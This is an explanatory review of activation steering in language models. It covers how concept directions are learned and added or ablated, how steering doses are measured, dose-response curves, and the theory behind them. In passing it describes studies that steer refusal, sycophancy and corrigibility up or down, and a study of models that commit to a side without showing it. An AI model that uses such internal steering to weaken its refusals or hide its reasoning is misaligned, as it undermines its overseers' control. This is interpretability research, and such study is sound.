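# Steering a language model by adding a concept direction: dose-response curves, overdose, and why a necessary direction may not give control

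## Background: adding a direction to a model's activations

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour while the model runs, without changing its prompt or its weights (the numbers set by training). An experimenter takes a vector that represents a concept or trait, such as flattery or a readiness to refuse, multiplies it by a chosen number, which acts as the dose, and adds the result to the model's internal state as the model produces text. The method requires access to the model's internals, so most published work uses models whose weights anyone can download.

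### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, picks one, appends it and repeats the process. To compute these probabilities, the model turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. The larger Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers and vectors of 8,192 numbers.

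Each layer computes an update from the current vectors and adds it to them. The vector at each token position is therefore the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the position's residual stream. Each layer's attention mechanism moves information from one position's stream to another's. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities.

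Because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, an experimenter can add a vector in the same way. A vector added at layer 13 becomes part of the input to every later layer, just as if layer 12 had produced it. Elhage and colleagues point out that information in the stream persists unless a later layer deletes it, so the added vector tends to persist too, though they saw hints that some components do delete information.

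### Concepts as directions

Steering by adding a vector assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) states as the idea that models encode high-level concepts as linear directions in the space of activations. Under this hypothesis, how far the residual stream extends along the "flattery" direction reflects how strongly flattery is present at that point in the computation, so adding a vector in that direction should increase it. The direction need not line up with any single one of the 4,096 numbers, and it usually involves a little of nearly all of them.

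In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) used five methods to learn a direction for positive versus negative sentiment in GPT-2, a small model. The five directions were similar, with cosine similarities (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) between 0.73 and 0.99, while a random direction's similarity to any of them never exceeded 0.03. Thirty positive and thirty negative English adjectives were enough to learn a direction whose highest and lowest values made sense even on the opening of *Harry Potter* in French. The direction still matches the concept only roughly, and Tigges and colleagues suspected that closer inspection would split it into several more specific kinds of sentiment.

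### Learning a direction as a difference of means

The simplest recipe is also the most common. Collect two sets of prompts that differ in the concept and, as far as possible, in nothing else. Run both sets through the model and record the residual stream at one chosen layer and token position. Average the recordings within each set, which gives two mean vectors, μ₊ for the prompts with the concept and μ₋ for those without. Then subtract:

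v = μ₊ − μ₋

The subtraction removes whatever the two sets share. If all the prompts are English questions about programming, "English", "question" and "programming" contribute equally to both averages and cancel. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) uses pairs of prompts that differ only in the answer letter at the end. Both prompts contain the same multiple-choice question, but one ends in the letter for the answer that shows the behaviour and the other in the letter for the answer that shows its opposite. The activations are recorded at that letter. In one of the questions, the two answers are to consent to or refuse a change that would make the model use more slang.

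Another option is to sort prompts by how the model responds. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, gave Llama 3.3 70B a hundred requests that were slightly off, such as a message with an unkind premise. The model answered most of them directly and asked a clarifying question in response to 42. The direction was the average activation before a clarifying question minus the average before any other reply, taken at layer 40 on the last token before the model began to write. This ties the direction to real behaviour, but the two groups of prompts are no longer matched. Requests that draw a clarifying question are also vaguer, so v will partly reflect vagueness. In fact, a classifier using the activations of a much smaller model, which had produced none of the replies, could predict the 70B model's behaviour with 72 percent balanced accuracy (50 is chance), compared with 87 percent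 using the 70B model's own activations.

### Adding the direction and removing it

With v in hand, steering is one line of arithmetic:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the residual stream at one token position and α is the steering coefficient. A negative α pushes h away from the concept. The size of the push depends on the length of v as well as on α, and that length differs between models and layers.

The experimenter also has to choose the layer and token positions at which to add the vector. Panickssery and colleagues tested each layer in turn with α at −1 and +1. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, which has 32 layers, they found the largest effects at layer 13 and its neighbours. They added the vector at every token position after the user's prompt, whereas Jalal-Kamali added it at every position, including those in the prompt.

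Directional ablation does the opposite job. Let u be the same direction scaled to length one. Then

h′ = h − (h·u)u

The dot product h·u measures how far h extends along u. The formula subtracts that component and leaves the part of h perpendicular to u unchanged. Experimenters usually repeat this at every layer, because later layers can otherwise add the component back.

A toy example with two numbers per vector shows how addition and ablation differ. Suppose μ₊ = (4, 6) and μ₋ = (1, 2), so v = (3, 4), which has length 5, and u = (0.6, 0.8). For a token whose stream is h = (5, 10), adding 2v gives (11, 18). Since h·u = 11, ablation subtracts 11u and leaves (−1.6, 1.2). For another token with h = (4, −3), h·u = 0, so ablation changes nothing, while adding 2v still shifts the stream by (6, 8). The change made by ablation therefore depends on how much of the direction the stream already contains,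 while the change made by addition is fixed.

Experimenters can test a direction's effect by adding more of it or by ablating (removing) it, but either test can mislead. The appendix to *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of personas in language models, describes ablating single features found by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many learned components. Removing one feature rarely changed the behaviour it was known to go with, because other features carried the same information. Adding the feature's direction avoided this problem but put the model into states outside its normal range. A standard precaution for both tests is a random-direction control, which repeats the intervention with a random vector of the same size to show how much of the effect any disturbance would have caused.

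Jalal-Kamali ran both tests on the clarifying-question direction. The added vector had unit length before scaling and the residual stream at layer 40 had a median length of 12.1, so the largest push was about as long as the stream itself. On 50 held-out requests the results were:

| α | −12 | −6 | −3 | 0 | +3 | +6 | +12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies asking a clarifying question | 0% | 4% | 16% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 86% |

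The text stayed fluent at both ends. The share rises at every step, but by 24 points from −3 to 0 and only 10 from 0 to 3. With 50 requests, those 10 points are five replies, so the exact shape of the curve is not very reliable.

Ablating the direction at all 80 layers cut the clarifying questions from 21 of 50 to 9. When the two halves of the data swapped roles, it cut them from 23 to 5. Ablating a random direction instead left 19 and 23, respectively. Tigges and colleagues found a similar contrast for sentiment. Ablating the sentiment direction lowered a model's accuracy in classifying film reviews from 100 percent to 62 percent, where guessing would give 50 percent, while ablating random directions changed it by less than one percent.

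### Measuring the response

Counting replies is one of several ways to put a number on behaviour. The cheapest uses the model's own probabilities. Present a question with two answers, one showing the behaviour and one its opposite, and read off their logits z₊ and z₋. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, scores each question as

p = e^(z₊) / (e^(z₊) + e^(z₋))

and averages over questions. This picks up shifts too small to change any actual reply. Its weakness is that it ignores every token except the two answers. A model so disturbed that nearly all its probability sits on gibberish still yields a tidy number between 0 and 1. Nor does a shift in multiple-choice answers guarantee the same shift in free writing, where Raj found that effects carried over unevenly.

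Counting something in the model's output avoids that problem, if there is something definite to count. The measure could be the share of texts containing wedding words or, in the economic games of *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), the number of dollars a model gives away.

For vaguer traits, researchers have a second language model score the output. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 rate answers from 1 to 10, and scales of 0 to 100 are now common. A single judge may be biased, so *PERSONA* (2026), a study of personality steering, repeated its scoring with judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The trait scores from all three rose as α went from −1 to +2. The result therefore doesn't depend on one company's model, though all three judges could share a bias.

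*Persona Vectors in Games* also tracks the projection of the activations onto the trait vector. This measure is the weakest evidence that steering worked, because adding the vector necessarily raises the projection, whether or not the output changes.

Plot any of these measures against the size of the addition and the result is a dose-response curve, a tool from pharmacology. Pharmacologists commonly fit an S-shaped curve with four parameters:

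R(d) = R₀ + (R∞ − R₀) / (1 + (m/d)^k)

R₀ is the response with no drug, R∞ is the plateau at high doses, and k is the steepness of the curve. The midpoint m, also written EC50, is the dose that gives half the full effect. The fit separates potency, which is how little of the drug is needed, from efficacy, which is the largest effect it can have, whereas calling a drug "strong" can mean either.

*Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) compared steering in ordinary chat with steering in agents, meaning models that work through a task with tools. In all five cases that allowed the comparison, steering looked stronger in the agent at some doses and weaker at others, so a test at a single dose cannot show how the two settings differ. The dose-response formula borrowed from pharmacology has limits when applied to steering. A steering dose can be negative, unlike a drug dose, and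 the formula assumes that the response levels off and stays level.

### Where the method came from

*Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) gave activation addition its name. Earlier researchers had run a separate numerical optimisation to find each steering vector. Turner's group instead ran two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", through the model, subtracted one set of activations from the other, multiplied the difference by a coefficient (typically below 15) and added the result to the activations near the start of a new prompt. In GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this changed the continuation of "I hate you because" from an insult to a declaration of love. Adding a wedding vector at the best layer raised the share of completions containing wedding words from about 2 percent to more than 90 percent.

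In early experiments, the group found that adding "Love" alone worked less well than adding "Love" and subtracting an equal multiple of "Hate", or even of a blank space. The paired additions also preserved the model's capabilities better. A plausible reason is that the activations for "Love" contain a good deal that has nothing to do with love, which the subtraction helps cancel, as described above. But the evidence was informal, and in another researcher's small blind trial the paired and unpaired versions performed about equally well.

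A vector computed from one pair of prompts is noisy. Panickssery and colleagues (often cited as Rimsky and colleagues, 2024) averaged over hundreds of pairs and called their method contrastive activation addition. They applied it to Llama 2 Chat for seven behaviours, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), refusal and corrigibility (accepting correction or modification). In their abstract, they claimed the method allowed "precise control over the degree of the targeted behavior". Most later studies of dose build on this version.

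The numbers in the same paper were less uniform. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the average probability of the corrigible answer rose from 0.45 to 0.57 to 0.83 as the coefficient went from −1 to 0 to +1. For the sycophantic answer, the figures were 0.56, 0.63 and 0.60, so a coefficient of +1 produced slightly less sycophancy than no steering. Larger coefficients made the model's writing worse, and the experimenters kept to a narrower range. Raj applied the same method to the same seven behaviours in four models and, by late 2026, described it as a constrained intervention "rather than a universal control knob".

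Adding more of a direction may always give more of the behaviour, or the behaviour may weaken past some dose. It is also unclear what unit to use for the dose, because a coefficient of 2 can be a small change in one model and a large one in another. Even if removing a direction weakens a behaviour, adding it may not control that behaviour. The two tests agreed for clarifying questions in Llama, but the arithmetic of adding and removing doesn't guarantee that they will agree.

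## How the dose is measured

Steering adds a multiple of the concept direction v to the residual stream h, giving h′ = h + αv. The added vector has length α‖v‖, where ‖v‖ is the length of v (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). How much it disturbs the model also depends on ‖h‖, the length of the residual stream. Because ‖v‖ and ‖h‖ both vary widely, the steering coefficient α does not measure the dose by itself.

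*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) measured average stream lengths of about 1,577 in a Qwen model, 772 in a Gemma model and 35 in a Llama model. It used vectors of length one and tested coefficients up to ±1,000, ±400 and ±10 respectively. A coefficient of 10 therefore adds a vector 29 percent as long as the stream in the Llama model and 0.6 percent as long in the Qwen model.

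*Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) needed coefficients of 8 to 14 to steer Llama and 200 to 1,200 to steer Gemma. The paper attributes the difference mainly to different conventions for the length of the feature vectors, and sensibly recommends reporting that length with the coefficient. But its steering formula already divides by the feature vector's length, so each coefficient equals the length of the vector added. The difference is more likely due to Gemma's longer residual-stream vectors.

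### One push in five units

Suppose a residual stream has length 100, a concept direction perpendicular to it has length 5, and α = 10. Suppose also that the stream's projection onto the direction has a standard deviation, σ, of 8 over ordinary text.

| Unit | Calculation | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| Multiples of the raw vector | α | 10 |
| Added length | α‖v‖ | 50 |
| Standard deviations of the natural projection | α‖v‖/σ | 6.25 |
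| Relative dose | α‖v‖/‖h‖ | 0.5 |
| Rotation | arctan(α‖v‖/‖h‖), if perpendicular | 26.6° |

The push also lengthens the stream from 100 to √(100² + 50²) = 111.8. If the experimenter had first scaled the direction to length one, the same α = 10 would have added a vector of length 10, giving a relative dose of 0.1, a rotation of 5.7 degrees and a shift of 1.25 standard deviations.

### Raw vectors and normalised vectors

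When the raw vector is a difference of means, multiples of it have a natural meaning, because a coefficient of 1 adds the whole average difference between the two sets of prompts. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of fear-related steering in a model that handles images and text, uses this unit for that reason. Its vectors were 33 to 59 long and the residual stream was 244 to 391 long, so a push as long as the stream, a relative dose of 1, would have been about seven times larger than any contrast in the data. The paper predicted that such a push would produce degenerate text. This is a good argument against a relative dose of 1 in that model, but a weaker one against relative dose as a unit, since a relative dose of about 0.14 is the same push as one raw vector.

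Doses measured in multiples of the raw vector are hard to compare because the vector's length depends on the prompts used to build it. *Genesis Steering* (Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues, 2026) compared refusal vectors built from different sets of examples. In Tülu-3-8B, an open model, their lengths ranged from 2.8 to 5.9. When the researchers scaled every vector to length one, the dose that first changed the model's response to the median prompt varied little from vector to vector. In multiples of the raw vectors, the same doses ranged from 0.8 to 2.5 on one set of harmful requests, mainly because the vectors differed in length. A push of length 6.8, for example, is about two and a half copies of the shortest vector but only slightly more than one copy of the longest. Longer vectors would therefore look more efficient even if their directions worked equally well.

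Scaling every vector to length one removes this problem, because α then equals the added length. As a compromise, Raj scaled the vectors for all seven behaviours at a given layer to their average length. This kept coefficients near their natural size, and a given coefficient added the same length for every behaviour. Neither method makes coefficients comparable between layers or models, so he also reported the added length as a fraction of the stream's average length.

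### Standard deviations of the natural projection

The length of an activation along a concept direction varies from prompt to prompt. Dividing the added length by the standard deviation of this variation shows how unusual the steered value is. In the example above, the push is moderate for the stream as a whole, turning it by less than 27 degrees, but it moves the stream 6.25 standard deviations along the concept direction, to a value that ordinary text would almost never produce.

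Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, derived a closely related quantity. They fine-tuned models to report when someone had added a concept vector to their activations, and modelled how detectable the addition should be with a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

Σ is the covariance matrix of the natural activations, which describes how much they vary in each direction and how variations in different directions are correlated. If variation along v is uncorrelated with variation in the other directions, the formula reduces to α‖v‖/σ, the length of the added vector in standard deviations. The formula predicts a sharp threshold. The fine-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B detected almost no additions at α below 1 and more than 90 percent at α = 2. But the experiment tested whether the model could report the vector, and other behaviour may change at quite a different dose.

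This unit also depends on the text used to estimate σ. A narrow set of prompts usually gives a small σ, which makes the same push measure as a much larger dose.

### Relative dose, and two meanings of "norm"

Relative dose is the simplest unit to carry between models, and *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses it for that purpose. The paper multiplies a direction of length one by a fraction of each token's own stream length, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, which lets four methods of finding a direction share the same scale. It also tested methods that rotate the activations or blend them with a transformed copy, and notes that their settings have no direct equivalent in additive steering.

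A more general version covers those cases too. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which steers models from one language to another, measures the change after it has happened:

ρ = ‖h′ − h‖/‖h‖

This measure works for any intervention, including ablation. Rotating the example stream by 26.6 degrees without changing its length gives ρ = 0.46, slightly less than the 0.5 for addition. In the paper, many effective settings had fairly small values of ρ, and larger values more often went with unstable or degenerate text.

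Equal relative doses need not have equal effects. *Look Before You Steer* (2026), a study of sparse-autoencoder features, scaled its pushes by the length of the activations, which rose from about 75 at layer 22 of a 2-billion-parameter model to about 188 at layer 24. Coherence collapsed at layer 24, which the paper attributes to pushes about 2.5 times as long as those at layer 22. But if the pushes grew in proportion to the activations, the relative dose was the same at both layers, and the later layer seems to have been more sensitive to it.

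The word "norm" causes a much larger error if a reader takes it the wrong way. It usually means length, but language-model code also makes heavy use of the root mean square (RMS), which is the square root of the *average* squared entry. For a vector of d numbers,

RMS(h) = ‖h‖/√d

A vector's length is about 45 times its RMS if it has 2,048 numbers, and 64 times if it has 4,096. *Hidden Commitment* (2026), a study of models that pick a side without showing it in their output, multiplies a direction of length one by the stream's RMS and by a number between 2 and 12. Even the highest setting, 12, would be a relative dose of only about 0.19 (12/64) in a model with 4,096 numbers per vector.

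Suppose a paper describes a push of "12.8 times the norm" in a model with 2,048 numbers per vector, and the direction has length one. If "norm" means RMS, the relative dose is 0.28 and a stream perpendicular to the direction turns by 16 degrees. If "norm" means length, the relative dose is 12.8 and the stream turns by nearly 86 degrees, so it points almost entirely along the concept direction. The direction's scale also needs checking, because a direction with an RMS of one has a length of 45, and the relative dose is then 12.8 even if "norm" means RMS.

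### Change of angle and change of length

Relative dose combines two changes, because adding a vector both turns the stream and alters its length. Let c be the cosine between the stream and the concept direction before steering, and g the relative dose. The cosine afterwards, in a formula that Pinto uses, is

(c + g)/√(1 + 2cg + g²)

and the stream's length is multiplied by the square root in the denominator. The worked example has c = 0. If c were 0.3, the same relative dose of 0.5 would turn the stream by only 22.5 degrees and lengthen it to 124.5. If c were −0.3, the stream would turn by 29.3 degrees and end up slightly shorter than before, at 97.5. Values of this size do occur. Pinto measured a cosine of −0.33 between the unsteered stream and a refusal direction in Llama 3.1 8B.

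If the residual stream starts perpendicular to the concept direction, relative doses of 1, 2 and 4 turn it by 45, 63 and 76 degrees, and no dose can turn it past 90. A behaviour that levels off as the relative dose rises might therefore still be changing at a constant rate per degree of rotation.

Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, separated the effects of angle and length in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They first trained linear classifiers to recognise truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity from the models' activations. Classifiers given only the length of the activations performed near chance, while those given activations scaled to length one did almost as well as those given the originals, so the information about these concepts lies in the activations' direction.

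They then steered each token to a chosen cosine γ with the concept direction. With a direction of length one, the coefficient this requires is

α = ‖h‖(γ√(1 − c²)/√(1 − γ²) − c)

Aparin and Gaintseva used four target cosines (0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7), which correspond to relative doses of 0.10, 0.31, 0.58 and 0.98 when the residual stream starts perpendicular to the concept direction. They reached each target in two ways: by ordinary addition, which usually lengthens the stream, and by rotation, which keeps its length fixed.

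At small angles, rotation and addition gave similar results. At large angles, rotation raised perplexity (how badly a model predicts ordinary text) far more than addition did, and lowered scores more on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The two methods had similar effects on the target concept on average, though this varied between models and datasets. At γ = 0.7, stretching the rotated stream to 1.2 times its original length cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 and changed the concept measures by no more than about 2.5 percentage points. Ordinary addition at the same target lengthens a stream that starts perpendicular to the concept direction by 40 percent, which is consistent with its milder side effects.

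The angle mostly set how strongly the concept appeared, and the length affected whether the text stayed usable. The pair suggest that a longer residual stream vector leaves more room for information other than the steered concept, but they did not test this directly. They also steered each model at only one layer, three quarters of the way through.

Even in their own data, length was not the only factor, and how the dose is spread across tokens evidently matters too. When they used one coefficient for all tokens and then restored each token's original length, the results were nearly the same as with plain addition. Turning every token by the same angle also preserved length, but it raised perplexity much more at high doses.

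A single coefficient gives some tokens a larger relative dose than others, because the length of the residual stream vector differs from token to token. In the models' own generated text, the standard deviation of this length was 11 to 16 percent of the mean in the instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models, 21 percent in Gemma 2 9B, and 90 percent in a Llama model without instruction tuning. Across all prompt tokens, it ranged from about 100 to 479 percent of the mean. Much of the variation across prompt tokens comes from the first token, whose vector can be far longer than the others in Llama and Qwen models.

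An average that includes the first token can therefore overstate the typical length and make the relative dose look too small. This may have affected the Qwen figure of 1,577 in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, which is an average over all prompt tokens. The tokens of the model's answers averaged about 840. A push of length 1,000 is a relative dose of 0.63 if divided by 1,577 and 1.19 if divided by 840.

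### A trend that depended on the unit

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) show in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* how a poor choice of unit can help produce a false finding. They steered five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, towards concepts such as Paris. When they used raw vectors with the same coefficient and relative depth in every model, the effect grew steadily with model size, as if larger models were easier to steer. But the same coefficient gave the models different doses, because the raw vector's length varied between 0.12 and 0.27 of the residual stream's length, with no clear relation to model size.

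The researchers then switched to relative doses and chose the best layer and dose for each model using a separate set of concepts. Steering still worked in every model, but the trend with model size was no longer statistically significant. On their log-probability measure, the effect rose by 0.31 per doubling of model size, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.73, so a moderate real increase is still possible.

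The apparent trend depended on the unit of dose, the measure of the effect, and the use of a fixed layer and dose, and correcting any one of the three removed it. Using relative dose was not enough to make the models comparable. At a relative dose of 1, two thirds of the way through each model, the share of concepts that passed all the tests varied irregularly between 25 and 88 percent. When the layer and dose were chosen separately for each model, the share stayed between 71 and 100 percent.

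### The midpoint dose

With a full dose-response curve, researchers don't have to pick one dose for every model. The midpoint dose (m, or EC50, in the four-parameter curve given earlier) produces a response halfway between the unsteered response and the plateau. If a model flatters users in 40 percent of replies without steering and the curve levels off at 90 percent, the midpoint dose is the one that gives 65 percent.

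Some studies report the dose at which a probability reaches 0.5. This can differ from the dose halfway between baseline and plateau, and it may not exist. *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026), a study of how models represent short and long time horizons, fitted two-parameter curves to its steering sweeps and reported the coefficient at which the probability was 0.5. In one condition, Gemma 2 2B already gave the long horizon a probability of 0.93 without steering, so the curve never rose through 0.5. A midpoint between baseline and plateau could still exist there, but it would be hard to measure because the probability could rise by only 7 percentage points.

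Researchers estimate all four parameters together by nonlinear least squares, which searches for the values that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the data. *An unbiased metric of antiproliferative drug effect in vitro* (2016) describes this method for drug data. For a curve of steepness k, going from 10 to 90 percent of the full effect requires multiplying the dose by 81^(1/k), which is 9 for k = 2 and 3 for k = 4.

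The dose d appears in the curve's formula only in the ratio m/d, where m is the midpoint. Changing the unit by a constant factor therefore rescales only m, so the midpoint has to be reported with its unit, while k is unitless. Converting doses to degrees changes the shape of the curve because the conversion is not a constant factor.

Pinto measured how far a better unit brings models together. In six cases of steering refusal up or down in chat, the midpoints ran from a coefficient of 4.8 in Llama 3.1 8B to 2,320 in Gemma 3 12B, a ratio of 479. Dividing each midpoint by the model's stream length reduced the ratio to 21.7. Without Gemma it was only 2.7. Relative dose removed most of the disagreement between the models, but someone who carried a relative dose from one of the others to Gemma could still have been badly wrong. (Midpoints can also shift between settings within one model.)

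A fitting program will return a midpoint even when the curve has no meaningful one. In one of Pinto's sweeps, with OLMo-2-7B working as an agent, the measured response rose to 0.995 at a dose of 30 and fell to about zero at 43. Only 2 of 200 replies were coherent at the higher dose. The program fitted a falling curve with a midpoint of 37.1. Pinto excluded the case from his conclusions.

### What a sweep should report

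Researchers must choose doses that show where the model's behavior changes. Pinto required at least five doses, with the largest at least four times the smallest and the midpoint of the change inside the range. Only one of the 25 pairs of chat and agent sweeps in his earlier data met this rule in both settings. Even five doses can fail to locate the change. In one of those sweeps, Llama 3.1 8B gave coherent refusals 72 percent of the time at a dose of 4 and never at 8, 12, 16 or 32. The midpoint could be almost anywhere between 4 and 8, and another dose above 8 would not help find it.

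Besides the unit and the layer, readers need to know which tokens were steered. *VERS* (2026), a method for steering models that reason before answering, uses a relative dose of 1 in its smallest model, but only at paragraph breaks in the reasoning, from the 256th generated token onwards. Applying the same relative dose at every token would be a much larger intervention in total. *Hidden Commitment* steers the last token of the prompt and the first 12 of the answer in one experiment, and a window that includes the last 32 prompt tokens in another.

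Random-direction controls have to match the real intervention in all these respects. *VERS* adds random vectors of the same relative size at the same tokens. One random vector is too few, since some have larger effects than others. Pinto used at least five at every dose, and *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* used five across its sweep and 50 at the coefficient of most interest.

A random vector of the same length as the concept direction may not disturb the model as much. Raj therefore added two stricter controls: vectors computed from the same examples with shuffled labels, and directions matched for how much they disturbed the model's output probabilities outside the target behaviour. The learned directions substantially outperformed both, which is better evidence that the particular direction mattered than a comparison with random vectors alone.

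## The case that a concept direction is a graded control

A direction that changes a behaviour more than matched random vectors do has some specific effect on that behaviour. On the most optimistic view, the effect is graded. The further an experimenter moves the residual stream along the direction, the more the model expresses the concept, until the concept is always present. If later layers use the stream's projection onto that direction to compute the next token, steering changes a quantity that the network already uses. On this view, equal increases in dose need not have equal effects, but a larger dose should never produce less of the concept.

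*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) formalizes this argument. It separates three claims that often share a name: the difference vectors for word pairs such as "king" and "queen" are roughly parallel, a linear formula can detect a concept in the activations, and adding a vector can change one concept without changing others. Steering depends on the third claim. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that researchers frequently cite the hypothesis as background for a method, which makes it easy to assume the third claim from evidence for the second.

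Their theorem about adding a vector follows from the last step of a language model. Let h be the final vector and w(y) the output vector of word y, so that the probability of y is proportional to exp(h·w(y)). The odds of "queen" against "king" are then exp(h·(w(queen) − w(king))). Adding c copies of a direction d multiplies these odds by

exp(c d·(w(queen) − w(king)))

Park and colleagues define the male-to-female direction so that its dot product with the difference between "queen" and "king" is positive, while its dot product with the difference between "king" and the French "roi" is zero. As the coefficient c grows, "queen" steadily becomes more likely relative to "king", and the balance between English and French stays the same.

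The theorem compares two words at a time and assumes that the experimenter has the true direction at the model's last step. In practice, experimenters usually have a difference of means from a middle layer.

### A simplified model

Taimeskhanov and colleagues (ICML 2026) analysed the difference of means itself. To make the mathematics tractable, they replaced the transformer with a much simpler network and the training text with an artificial dataset.

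In the dataset, concepts are disjoint sets of tokens. One example has nine tokens in three concepts: the lower-case letters a, b and c, the capitals A, B and C, and the Greek letters α, β and γ. Every context contains tokens from only one concept, as in "aab" or "ABB", though the next token may come from another concept. Each token z has probability a_z after contexts of its own concept and a lower probability b_z after contexts of any other concept.

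The network stores one vector h for each context and multiplies it by a matrix W to get the logits. It has no attention, no layers between the steered vector and the output, and no normalisation, the step in which a transformer rescales the stream before using it. The proof also assumes perfect training, in which the network's probabilities exactly match those in the data. That is attainable for such a simple dataset. In one training run, the loss reached 1.3318, against a theoretical minimum of about 1.3317.

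Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge that their treatment of concepts is unrealistic. Real contexts mix several concepts, and no fixed list of words makes up an abstract concept such as dishonesty.

### How steering changes each word's probability

Since v is a difference of means and the network only multiplies by W, the steered logits are

W(h + αv) = Wh + α(average concept logits − average non-concept logits)

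With perfect training, each logit equals the logarithm of the token's probability in the data, plus a constant that is the same for every token in that context. The constants have no effect on the final probabilities. Steering therefore adds αM(z) to the logit of token z, where

M(z) = average of log p(z | concept context) − average of log p(z | non-concept context)

The paper calls M the token's log-odds. It measures how much likelier the token is after concept contexts than after the others. Turning the logits back into probabilities gives

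p_α(z) = p(z)e^(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′)e^(αM(z′))

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary and makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Apart from that rescaling, steering multiplies each word's probability by e^(αM). A word with M = 2 gets a factor of 7.4 at α = 1 and 54.6 at α = 2.

In the artificial dataset, M is positive for every word in the target concept because a_z is larger than b_z. M is zero or negative for every other word, since some non-concept contexts may favour that word.

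### Why the concept's total follows an S-shaped curve

Let F be the total probability of all the words in the target concept. Differentiating the formula above gives

dF/dα = F(1 − F)(M_in − M_out)

M_in is the average M over the concept's words, and M_out is the average over all other words, with each word weighted by its current probability. M_in is always positive and M_out is always zero or negative, so increasing the dose always raises F. This is the main result of the paper's Theorem 3.6. The curve is S-shaped because the factor F(1 − F) is largest when the concept has half the probability and shrinks towards zero as that probability approaches 0 or 1.

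Take four words with probabilities 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4, the first two of which belong to the concept. At α = 1 the calculation is:

| Word | In the concept | Probability before | M | Factor e^M | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.1 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.739 | 0.610 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.1 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.272 | 0.224 |
| 3 | No | 0.4 | −1 | 0.37 | 0.147 | 0.121 |
| 4 | No | 0.4 | −2 | 0.14 | 0.054 | 0.045 |

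The concept's total rises from 0.20 to 0.83, and at α = 2 it reaches 0.99. (The total can rise even while one of the concept's own words loses probability to another.)

In this example the difference between M_in and M_out is 3 at every dose, so the odds of the concept are exactly 0.25e^(3α). Each unit of α multiplies the odds by about 20, from 0.25 at α = 0 to about 5 at α = 1 and 101 at α = 2. The first unit adds 63 percentage points to the concept's probability and the second only 16. The midpoint dose is about 0.6. The control is linear in log-odds, but measured in percentage points it is sensitive at low doses and has almost no effect at high ones.

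The proof doesn't need all of the listed assumptions. Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out that it works for any data in which M is positive for all the concept's words and for no others. Even this condition is stronger than necessary, because the derivative shows that F rises at any dose where M_in exceeds M_out.

A single token outside the concept can break that condition. If the example also includes a full stop, with a starting weight of only 0.001 but M = 3, the concept's total still rises to 0.93 at α = 2. But the full stop's factor grows fastest, so the total then falls to 0.50 at α = 4.6 and returns to its starting value of 0.20 at α = 6. The guarantee depends on whether any unrelated token gains more from the learned direction than the concept's own words do.

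The two theories seem to disagree about the probabilities of other concepts, which stay constant in Park and colleagues' theorem but can fall in the simplified model. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the assumptions and how each paper defines a concept's probability. A word can be both French and feminine, so the probability of French words can change without affecting the probability of feminine words. But if concepts are disjoint sets of words, one can gain probability only if others lose it.

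### The same curve from other starting points

Experiments had already shown the S-shaped curve. In *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space*, von Rütte, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2024) steered four models of the Llama 2 and Mistral families towards concepts such as truthfulness, humour and creativity. They found that the effect grew in proportion to the coefficient until the concept was always present or always absent, so they fitted a tanh curve, which has the same S shape on a different scale. In the best setting for compliance with requests, steering Mistral towards or away from compliance moved the share of compliant replies between roughly 0 and 98 percent. The best setting for creativity covered only 24 to 53 percent.

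Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, derived the curve from probability theory. They treat the model as weighing two hypotheses, for example that it should answer as a narcissist or that it should not. Examples in the prompt supply evidence, and steering changes the starting odds. If the concept is linear in the activations, the two effects add:

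log-odds of the behaviour = b + aα + E(N)

Here b is the starting value, a is the effect of one unit of steering, and E(N) is the evidence from N examples. For fixed N, the probability is an S-shaped function of α.

The formula was tested on yes-or-no questions about five personas, including psychopathy and narcissism, with up to 128 examples in the prompt. In both the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1, its predictions for doses left out of the fitting had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. It also predicted how many examples the model needed at each dose before switching to the persona, with a correlation of 0.97.

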